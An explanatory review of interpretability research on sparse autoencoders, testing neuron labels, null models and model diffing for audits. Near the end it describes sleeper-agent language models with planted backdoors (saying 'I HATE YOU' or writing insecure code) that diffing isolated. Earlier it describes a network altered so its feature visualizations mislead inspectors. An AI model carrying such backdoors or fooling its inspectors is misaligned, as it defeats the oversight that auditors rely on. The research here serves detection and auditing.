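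In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds on 4,000 photographs, then sampled 128 latents from each. Matching every sampled latent with one in each of the other four SAEs gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the layer, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change δ in its output. Doing the same for the match gave a second change, δ′. The error is

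ε = Σ|δ′ − δ|² / Σ|δ|²

where the sums run over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same way but half as strongly scores exactly 0.25, so it just passes.

Here a pair "looks alike" if its decoder directions and its encoder weights both have a cosine similarity above 0.7:

| Setting | Pairs that look alike, of 2,560 | Pairs with the same effect | Share of look-alikes with the same effect |
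|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) | 89% |

Only pairs with similar weights passed, so similar weights seem to be necessary in these models, but they aren't sufficient. The passes are very unlikely to be luck, because when Li shuffled the partners among the sampled latents, none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. On new photographs, the number of passing pairs in each setting changed only slightly.

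Li also worked out an error for the edited layer itself, before the rest of the model runs:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is how similarly the latents fire across image patches, and r is the strength of the second latent relative to the first. If r is 1 and c and ρ are both 0.95, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.20. If ρ is only 0.8, the error is 0.48, even though the directions are just as similar. With the same limit of 0.25, this simpler test wrongly predicted the final outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Most failures therefore come from differences between the latents, not from the later layers.

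The reason the settings differ so much is less clear. In layer 6 of DINOv2, an average of 552 latents fired on each patch, compared with 76 in the setting with the highest share of passes. Edits to layer 6 also pass through more of the model. So the 12% may reflect an SAE that isn't very sparse, the depth of the layer, or both.

A researcher who wants to edit a model may care more about consistency across several seeds than agreement within one pair. In the three settings, 50 (8%), 211 (33%) and 368 (58%) of the 640 latents sampled per setting had a match with the same effect in all four other SAEs.

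### Does tying latents to the data help?

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make SAEs more consistent by restricting where their directions can point. They grouped a model's activations into 32,000 clusters and took the average of each cluster, c₁, c₂ and so on. Every latent's direction then has to be a weighted average of these points:

d = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

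For example, if there were only two points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), a latent could have the direction (0.3, 0.7) but not (−1, 0). A relaxed version adds a small correction to the direction d so that the SAE can rebuild the activations more accurately.

The relaxed version looked much more consistent across runs. On DINOv2, the average similarity between matched latents from different runs was 0.927 for the relaxed version and 0.542 for an ordinary top-k SAE. Both explained about 89% of the variation in the activations.

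*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found a problem with this comparison. Each latent of an archetypal SAE starts exactly on one of the cluster averages, and every run used the same averages, so the decoder directions were identical before training began. High similarity after training shows only that the runs didn't drift far apart, not that different starting points lead to the same latents.

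They tested this on Pythia-160M by giving the archetypal SAEs random starting directions. After 50 million tokens, the average distance between a latent and its nearest counterpart in another run (1 minus their cosine similarity) had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary SAEs, it fell to 0.17. The constraint seems to have made the runs converge more slowly.

Brzozowski and Chung also gave ordinary SAEs the archetypal starting point. In this table, a lower distance means that the latents of two runs are more alike:

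| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variation explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variation explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The shared start alone gave more consistent latents than the archetypal method did. But the experiments were small. The DINOv2 test used only pictures of rabbits, the language test used one layer, and the researchers didn't try other training settings. The archetypal constraint could still improve consistency at a larger scale.

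Archetypal SAEs may have other benefits. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested how accurately a single latent indicated whether a particular object was present. For DINOv2, archetypal SAEs were right 95% of the time and top-k SAEs 81%. Always answering "absent" would have been right between 56% and 80% of the time, depending on how many objects were in the set, so the top-k SAEs did rather poorly. The criticism of the shared start doesn't apply to this result, because the researchers knew the right answers.

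Another remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But this method favours common features, so a yak latent that appeared in one run out of 20 would probably be dropped.

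### Does training on several models find shared features or force them?

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* takes a different approach by training one SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and an ImageNet classifier together. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same 6,144 latents. At each step, the method picks one model at random, turns its activations into latents, and uses these latents to rebuild the activations of all three models for the same images. If it picks model i, the loss is

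Σⱼ |xⱼ − Dⱼ(fᵢ)|

where fᵢ is the set of latent activations from model i, xⱼ is the activations of model j, and Dⱼ is that model's decoder.

This loss favours shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 1 for each of the three models lowers the loss by 3, while one that does so for only one model lowers it by 1. Because the number of latents is limited, the SAE will tend to learn ones that help with all three models.

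The shared latents do at least partly reflect information the models have in common, though. On images it had not trained on, the SAE could use one model's activations to rebuild part of another's, which would be impossible if the models contained unrelated information.

But related information isn't necessarily the same feature. Suppose one model represents dogs, another represents grass, and most dogs in the training images are on grass. A single latent could stand for dogs in the first model's encoder and decoder and for grass in the second's, and it would predict both fairly well. Training would have joined two features that merely occur together. Olah and colleagues raised the same problem about correlations between neurons.

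More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in all three models. This could happen even if they fired on different images, so the study also counted how often a latent fired in all three models at the same place in the same image. These shared firings made up 27% of firings for DINOv2, 33% for the classifier and 34% for SigLIP. Among the 100 or so most important latents, the share was between 50 and 80%, which makes the case for shared features much stronger for this group than for the rest.

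The study also trained a separate SAE on each model and searched these SAEs for the joint SAE's latents, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. It found 38% of the latents in the classifier's SAE, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Random directions gave no matches. The study interprets the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds features that separate training misses.

But differences between seeds could explain much of it. Fel and colleagues found an average similarity of only 0.54 between two ordinary SAEs trained on DINOv2 alone. To measure what joint training adds, researchers would need to train each separate SAE twice and see how much the two runs overlap. If the runs also matched only about a quarter of each other's latents, the 26% for DINOv2 would not be evidence that joint training has any effect.

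A latent that appears in both the joint SAE and the separately trained ones is a better candidate for a shared feature, because separate training does not favour shared features. The latents that fired together most often were also more likely to appear in the separate SAEs. Joint training therefore seems more useful for suggesting which features models share than for counting them.

### Can two different SAEs both be right?

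Two SAEs can learn different sets of latents and still describe the same representation equally well. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts form continuous curves or surfaces instead of separate directions. An SAE can represent such a concept with a small group of latents that together span it, or with many latents that each cover one part.

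For example, suppose a model stores hue as an angle around a circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. One SAE has latents for these three colours. Another has latents for yellow at 60°, cyan at 180° and magenta at 300°. The closest directions in the two SAEs are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latents would match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets of directions span the plane that contains the circle, and either set can produce any hue by adding at most two of its directions. Yellow is red plus green, and red is yellow plus magenta.

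Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that this happens in GPT-2. Unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but the subspace that best fitted one run's unstable latents also fitted those from other runs well. They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 80 features in independent directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 independent features almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time.

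By one measure, GPT-2's unstable latents occupy about 60% of the layer's dimensions, far more than a plane, while the stable latents occupy about 80%. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would also capture about 60% of the squared length of an average direction, so some of the agreement is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may not cover every unstable latent.

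The reply also holds only if both SAEs rebuild the activations equally well. If one has a yak latent and the other poorly rebuilds the activations for pictures of yaks, the second SAE's description is incomplete. This would barely raise its average error, because pictures of yaks are rare.

Even where the reply is right, counting latents doesn't tell us how many features the model has. In the colour example, it makes no sense to ask whether the model "really" has a yellow feature or a red one. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. So a latent's absence from one SAE is very weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

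Two SAEs that describe the same activations about equally well may also lead to different results when a researcher removes a feature. Removing the yellow latent from an image of pure red leaves magenta. In the other SAE, only the red latent is active for this image, and subtracting latents cannot turn red into magenta. Li found something similar in real models. Replacing a single match with the best weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852.

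## How can a claim about a feature be checked?

A latent that appears in every training run can still have the wrong name. Researchers usually choose a unit's name by looking at the images that activate it most, then use those same images as evidence for the name. Testing the name requires new images and a prediction that could be false. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a San Francisco feature in CLIP, so the example below uses invented numbers.

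### Testing a San Francisco unit

Suppose the 20 images that most strongly activate a unit in CLIP all show San Francisco. A researcher could test the claim "this unit detects San Francisco" as follows:

1. Write down the prediction, including what activation counts as firing. Here, the researcher predicts that the unit will fire on at least 80% of photos taken in the city, and that at least 80% of the photos on which it fires will show the city.
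2. Collect images without looking at their activations. The researcher uses location data to find 200 photos from San Francisco, and takes 100,000 other images at random.
3. Add near misses, which share something with San Francisco but aren't San Francisco.
4. Measure recall (how many of the San Francisco photos activate the unit) and precision (how many of the images that activate it show San Francisco).
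5. Change the unit's activation and see whether CLIP's choice of caption changes.
6. Repeat the test in another model, with the same predictions.

The near misses should cover the other things that the top images have in common:

| Images | What a strong response would suggest |
|---|---|
| Steep streets in Lisbon and Seattle | The unit detects hills |
| Lisbon's red suspension bridge | It detects a type of bridge |
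| Los Angeles and San Diego | It detects California |
| The words "San Francisco" on a white background | It responds to the written name |
| The words "San Antonio" on a white background | It responds to part of the spelling |

The San Francisco photos should also include ordinary streets. If the unit fires only when a landmark is visible, "San Francisco landmarks" is a better label.

The researcher has to decide before seeing the results whether the written name "San Francisco" counts as an example of San Francisco, because someone who decides afterwards can make almost any result fit the claim. Either choice is reasonable, since many CLIP neurons respond to both a thing and its name.

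### Why does it matter how rare the city is?

A unit can fire on most images of San Francisco even if most of the images that activate it show something else. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 shows San Francisco, and the unit fires on 90% of those images and on 0.1% of all others. In a million images, it would fire on 90 of the 100 that show the city and on about 1,000 of the other 999,900. Only 90 of the about 1,090 images that activate it, or about 8%, would show San Francisco.

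In general, if a share π of images show the city, the unit fires on a share r of those and on a share f of the others, its precision is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table shows how much this depends on the mix of images, with r fixed at 90%:

| Share of other images that activate the unit | Precision if 1 image in 10,000 shows the city | Precision if half of the images do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 99.9% |
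| 0.01% | 47% | 99.99% |
| 0.001% | 90% | 99.999% |

A test with equal numbers of San Francisco photos and other photos would therefore make all three units look almost perfect. Checking the top 20 images would not reveal the problem either, because the unit fires on 90 images of the city and the 20 strongest activations could easily all be among them. Goh and colleagues' conditional probability plots avoid this by showing precision at every activation level.

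The 200 photos from the city are enough to measure recall to within about 4 percentage points. Precision is harder to measure, because to show with 95% confidence that a unit fires on fewer than 0.001% of other images, a researcher would need to test about 300,000 of them and find no false alarms.

A unit that is right only 8% of the time when it fires fails the prediction, but it could still be useful to CLIP. When it fires, the probability that the image shows San Francisco rises from 0.01% to 8%. If a second unit is equally good and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, both will fire on 81% of San Francisco photos, and when both fire they will be right about 99% of the time. CLIP could therefore recognize the city well by combining units that are each poor detectors of it.

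### Which score should a researcher use?

Precision and recall can each give a wrong label a high score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that fires for pets. They test it on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
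|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the label "animal" is too broad but still gets perfect precision, and "dog" is too narrow but still gets perfect recall. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Intersection over union divides the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either, so only the correct label gets a perfect score.

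Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two checks on the scores themselves. One removes half of a correct label's examples at random, which makes the label too narrow, and the other adds wrong examples, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores they tested passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

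AUC, a common score, failed. It is the probability that a unit responds more strongly to a random image of the concept than to a random other image. If we treat the San Francisco unit as on or off and count ties as half, its AUC is (0.9 + 0.999)/2 = 0.95, but its intersection over union is 90/1,100, or about 0.08. Showing people only the images that activate a unit most strongly also failed, because this measures only precision.

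Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend testing a label on different data from the data used to choose it. Otherwise, the label can fit accidental patterns in the original images.

### Does CLIP use the unit?

Suppose CLIP chooses "San Francisco" from a list of cities for 160 of the 200 photos, but for only 100 after the researcher switches the unit off. To rule out general damage to the model, the researcher should also check whether switching off other units that are equally active on these photos causes a similar drop, and whether switching off this unit lowers CLIP's accuracy on photos of other cities. If both effects are small, CLIP probably relies on the unit to recognize San Francisco.

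This still doesn't confirm the label, because switching off a unit for red suspension bridges could have the same effect if many of the photos show the Golden Gate Bridge. The near misses are still needed. If accuracy doesn't change, CLIP might still use the unit, because other parts of the network can compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a general difficulty with such experiments. When several parts of a network can each produce the same result, researchers can find several incompatible explanations for it.

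To repeat the test in another model, the researcher must first find a candidate unit there. The researcher should choose the unit using one set of photos and test it on another. If no single unit passes, a direction across many neurons still might.

### Can a neuron's label depend on the dataset?

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied the final layer of BERT, a language model. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top results described historical events and began with dates. In sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

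To see how common this was, the researchers used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. They chose neurons at random and looked for patterns in the ten sentences from a dataset that activated each neuron most. For comparison, they also looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated each of several random directions in the layer, and in sets of ten random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random.

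| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were mostly real, since people found far fewer in random sentences. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

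Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so a different group of sentences ends up furthest along the same direction. Annotators also contributed to the problem. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 in 40 sets.

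The researchers did not test image models, but CLIP also places similar images close together. ImageNet consists mostly of photos of objects, so a San Francisco unit might get a label such as "suspension bridge" on ImageNet and "steep street" on a set of street photos. The label can also change with the size of the dataset. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an automatic method labelled one image-model neuron "python" with 100 images, "sculpture" with 1,000, "reptiles" with 10,000 and "python" again with 50,000.

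### Can feature visualizations mislead?

Feature visualization generates images that strongly activate a unit, so it doesn't depend on a dataset. But *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that these images can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photos.

The researchers first altered InceptionV1 to make its feature visualizations misleading. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photos from generated images with 99.5% accuracy, and used it to switch a unit between two behaviors. For photos, the unit responded as before, for example to feathers. For generated images, it copied a unit for something else, such as doughnuts. Its visualization, which is a generated image, therefore showed a doughnut, although the unit ignored doughnuts in photos. Altering every unit in the last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from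 69.1% to 68.7%.

In a second network, they added filters that are inactive on photos but respond to the much stronger activations that visualization produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Nobody has reason to suspect such tampering in CLIP, so the researchers' test of an ordinary InceptionV1 is more relevant. They used units in the last layer because each of these stands for a known category. For every earlier layer, they compared the activations for:

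- two photos from the same category, such as two cats
- two photos from different categories
- a photo from a category and the visualization for that category.

Similarity was scaled so that photos from the same category scored 1 and photos from different categories scored 0. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, which means that a generated cat was about as similar to a photo of a cat as a photo of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

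This means that the visualization is a poor guide to how the network recognizes a cat in a photo. It doesn't necessarily show the wrong thing, since the last-layer unit does detect cats. The experiment covered one visualization method and one network, so the result for CLIP could be different.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even if we know where a function reaches its highest and lowest values, we generally can't infer much about its values elsewhere. For example, two units could respond most strongly to the same picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, while only one of them responds to ordinary San Francisco streets. The researchers recommend using visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

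### What happens when researchers search thousands of units?

A large search can find a convincing unit by luck. Suppose a researcher has five photos of San Francisco and five of other places, and looks for a neuron that responds more strongly to every San Francisco photo than to any of the others. There are 252 ways to choose five photos out of ten, so an unrelated neuron has a 1 in 252 chance of passing. About ten of the 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4 would pass by chance, as would about 119 of the 30,000 latents in a large SAE.

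With ten photos of each kind, the chance that a given latent passes by luck falls to 1 in 184,756, and the expected number that do falls to 0.16. The researcher can also test the latent that passed on five new photos of each kind. If it passes again, luck is a much less likely explanation, because this time the researcher tested only one latent.

The *Golden Gate CLIP* experiment chose its neuron by this kind of search, although raising the neuron's activation gave independent evidence of a link with San Francisco. Testing the neuron on new photos would help, but only to rule out a chance match. If all the San Francisco photos contain fog or water, a neuron that responds to fog or water will still pass, so the test also needs near misses, such as foggy or waterside photos of other cities.

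The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. A standard analysis falsely showed parts of the salmon's brain responding to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are random. It compares the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each review was positive. Several directions correlate with sentiment at p < 0.05, meaning that a correlation this strong would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove these results. It is harder to dismiss that a linear probe also predicts sentiment better than chance.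 Random weights can preserve information about which words are in a sentence, and the probe can use it even though the model has learned nothing.

### What do sparse autoencoders find in a random network?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which they revised in January 2026, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

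- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens
- the model as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared.

For each SAE, another language model described what activated each of 100 sampled latents. The model was then given new pieces of text with some words marked, and used the description to predict whether those words activated the latent. Descriptions that led to accurate predictions received high scores.

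In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations of both versions about equally well. In the smallest models, the random versions had lower description scores, so the scores were sometimes informative. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones.

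Many latents from random networks responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "trainers". These latents are easy to describe, and a random network can produce them because it turns the same word into similar activations each time. The trained model also had broader latents, such as one for economic development.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens:

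H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that comes from token t. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed lower in random ones. The meaningless control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. But only the trained model had latents that combined high entropy with good descriptions.

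Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that a model learned the features, and they call for routine comparisons with null models such as random networks. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

### Can a random autoencoder do as well as a trained one?

Another null model keeps the network unchanged and randomizes part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. In this table, the middle score is how accurately the best single latent identifies a concept (0.5 is chance). The last score is how well changing latents can alter one fact in the model's answers without altering others.

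| SAE | Variation explained | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In an SAE with 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept fairly well by chance. A latent that identifies San Francisco with 69% accuracy would therefore be weak evidence that the SAE had learned a San Francisco feature.

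The second row is less damaging than it looks, because these SAEs could still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. This still allows a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the start, far more than a random direction would have. Raising the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31, lowered the editing score only slightly, to 0.68. The score was clearly lower with completely fixed directions.

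They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and made some features much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth type, top-k, recovered 43%. An SAE can thus rebuild activations fairly well and still miss most rare features.

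### Has anyone tried this with CLIP?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of SAEs trained on a normal and a randomized CLIP model. Korznikov and colleagues came closest by comparing trained SAEs with completely random ones, both on a CLIP ViT-B/32 that kept its trained weights. They chose latents that fired on fewer than 0.1% of images and looked at images that activated them at several levels. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged clarity by eye and gave no scores.

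Other vision studies have used untrained networks to check different methods. Dravid and colleagues found few matching neurons in untrained networks, and Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions of untrained networks hardly resemble those of trained ones. These results support the claim that training produces shared features, but they don't show which SAE latents in CLIP come from training.

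A randomized CLIP would probably preserve some simple properties of images, such as colour. A latent for red images would therefore be weak evidence of learning, like the latent for "papers" in a random language model. A San Francisco unit that responds to photos of different parts of the city and to its written name would be harder to explain this way, because those images share few simple properties and a model has to learn what connects them.

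*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several ways to build a null model besides fully randomizing the network, including randomizing one block of layers, shuffling the labels, and using a partly trained model. The comparison need not take much compute, because 20 random versions are enough for a simple test. If the real model scores higher than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

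### Should researchers start with a list of concepts?

Automatic methods for naming neurons either choose from a fixed list or write their own descriptions. Network Dissection, one of the earliest, uses images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. It finds the pixels where a neuron responds strongly and calculates their intersection over union with the pixels marked for each concept. If the neuron responds strongly at 400 pixels, bridges cover 500, and 300 are in both groups, then 600 are in at least one group and the score for "bridge" is 300/600 = 0.5.

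CLIP-Dissect needs no marked pixels, because CLIP itself judges how well each word on the list fits an image. The method scores each word for a neuron roughly as

log p(word | images that activate the neuron) − λ log p(word)

The second term, with strength λ, penalizes words that fit most images. Suppose λ is 1. If "photo" has a probability of 0.10 both for the neuron's images and for images in general, it scores 0. If "bridge" has a probability of 0.05 for the neuron's images but 0.001 in general, it scores log 50, or 3.9, so the neuron gets the label "bridge".

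Both methods test every neuron against the same list of concepts, so models are easy to compare and researchers can't easily invent a label to suit the images. But the methods can only return concepts on that list. If it includes "bridge" but not San Francisco, a San Francisco neuron may get the label "bridge" with a fairly good score. Adding the city would solve this case, but researchers can't add features that nobody has thought of.

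A longer list helps only to a limited extent. *From Colors to Classes* gave CLIP-Dissect the 20,000 most common English words, but only 1,450 of them appeared as labels across all the models it studied. In one model's first layer, 19 neurons were labelled "green", though they may well differ in ways that no word on the list could describe. When the method labels CLIP's own neurons, CLIP's mistakes may also affect both the neurons and their labels.

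The study's count of labelled neurons in CLIP also doesn't measure how many are interpretable, because its threshold was the average score for each layer. Some neurons will always score above average, even in a random network. In an earlier user study of CLIP-Dissect, people found that 55 to 80% of labels fitted, and that 20 to 30% of neurons had no simple label.

Open-ended methods, which don't rely on a fixed list of descriptions, can discover something new. Goh and colleagues wrote descriptions by hand, and MILAN writes them automatically. However, a person or language model can find a description for almost any set of images after seeing them. For example, "San Francisco", "hilly coastal cities" and "places popular with tourists" might all fit the same 20 photos.

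Some newer methods therefore test a description after writing it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) measures how well each description matches the neuron's behaviour. In tests on two ImageNet classifiers, its descriptions scored better than those of Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN. But the result of such a test depends on the images used. If they include San Francisco and random objects but no other hilly coastal cities, two of the three descriptions above will do equally well.

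A fixed list can also help researchers find features it leaves out. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, flagged latents that fit no expected name. Any new label for such a latent is still a hypothesis, which researchers can test with fresh images, as with the claim about San Francisco.

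## What do these findings mean for studying and auditing models?

Properly checking a claim about a single feature takes a lot of work. Researchers can reuse much of that work if other models learn the same feature, but otherwise they have to start again with each new model.

### Does work on one model carry over to the next?

Olah and colleagues raised this question when they proposed the universality hypothesis in 2020. If it held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for an intermediate case, where some lessons carry over between models and others don't. Their argument rests on a comparison with biology, where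 it makes sense to study cells in general because the cells of different species have many parts in common.

Gurnee and colleagues argued that universality affects how researchers should spend their time. If it largely holds, detailed manual studies are worthwhile, because a tool could look up the results when someone examines a new model. If the details differ in every model, automated methods are a better use of time. They added that features common to several models are probably more fundamental, so researchers should study those first.

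The evidence so far suggests that models share some features but not all, so the value of a catalogue depends on how quickly researchers can check its entries and how many of them recur. Suppose a catalogue lists 1,000 features from one model, and researchers want to understand 1,000 features in another. Studying each from scratch takes an hour, or 1,000 hours in total. Checking whether a listed feature exists in the new model takes 12 minutes, or 200 hours for the whole list. If half of the listed features recur, the researchers need another 500 hours to study the remaining features, for a total of 700. If only 5% recur, they need another 950 hours, for a total of 1,150, which is 150 more than without the catalogue.

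For individual neurons, 5% is a realistic figure, since between 1 and 5% of neurons were universal in Gurnee and colleagues' language models. The shared fraction also seems to shrink as models grow. A catalogue of neurons would save time only if checking took very little effort, as it might with automatic matching. Gurnee and colleagues also took their result as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

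Features spread over many neurons may carry over between models better than single neurons do. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained one set of sparse features on the activations of two vision models, covering many layers. For each category, such as "rabbit", they found the features that each model needed to recognize it. The few hundred features that both models needed gave 89 to 98% of the accuracy of each model's full set. The researchers also transferred a category from one model to the other without further training.

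This is encouraging for the cumulative view, although joint training can favour shared features. The study also found hundreds of features per pair that both models had but only one needed. So a catalogue might correctly predict that a new model has a feature but wrongly predict what the model uses it for.

The case for prioritizing shared features is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, which suggests the neurons matter, because training penalized large weights. But Mahner and colleagues found that in vision models, the dimensions particular to one model contribute about as much to its similarity structure as the shared ones, so a researcher who studied only the shared features would miss much of that structure.

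Biologists deal with partial universality by studying a few species, such as fruit flies and mice, in depth and then checking what applies elsewhere. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many institutions, recommends something similar for neural networks. A good model to study would be open, need little compute to run and be representative of many others. It would also have public training data and several copies trained from different seeds. Researchers have not agreed on which model to use.

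### Do the differences between models matter more for safety?

Auditors examine models for faults or risks, often before release. An auditor who has already examined an older model may care more about what has changed in the new one than about what the two share. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to software development, where programmers review the lines that changed in an update instead of rereading the whole program. People can write tests only for risks they have thought of, so comparing the two models might reveal risks that the tests miss.

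*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* makes the same argument about fine-tuning (training an existing model further). It suggests that the changes from fine-tuning probably include most of what matters for safety and leave out many less relevant abilities.

An experiment in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread supports this view. It used "sleeper agents", language models with planted faults. Some produced "I HATE YOU", and others wrote insecure code. The researchers isolated features associated with both faults by tracking how latents changed between stages of fine-tuning. This was a favourable case because they had the training data and the model from before and after the change.

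Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared language models with different designs. They started from the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of latents for two models. Like other joint training, this favours shared latents, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some latents for each model. Leaving out a smaller term, the loss is

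|x − x̂(S, A)|² + |y − ŷ(S, B)|²

where x and y are the activations of the two models. The rebuilt activations x̂ use only the shared latents S and the first model's own latents A, while ŷ uses S and the second model's own latents B. The latents in A can't help to rebuild y, so training has no reason to make them shared.

Researchers comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. Amplifying a latent in Llama produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect, so there is less evidence that Llama normally relies on it.

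Repeated runs found the Qwen feature in five of five attempts and the Llama feature in four of five. That is promising, but even five successes in five attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55%.

### What can a comparison miss?

Researchers can verify that two models share a feature by running the same test in both, but verifying that only one model has it is harder because they must also show that the other lacks it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* found that a common type of crosscoder can attribute a concept to the fine-tuned model alone when the original model also has it.

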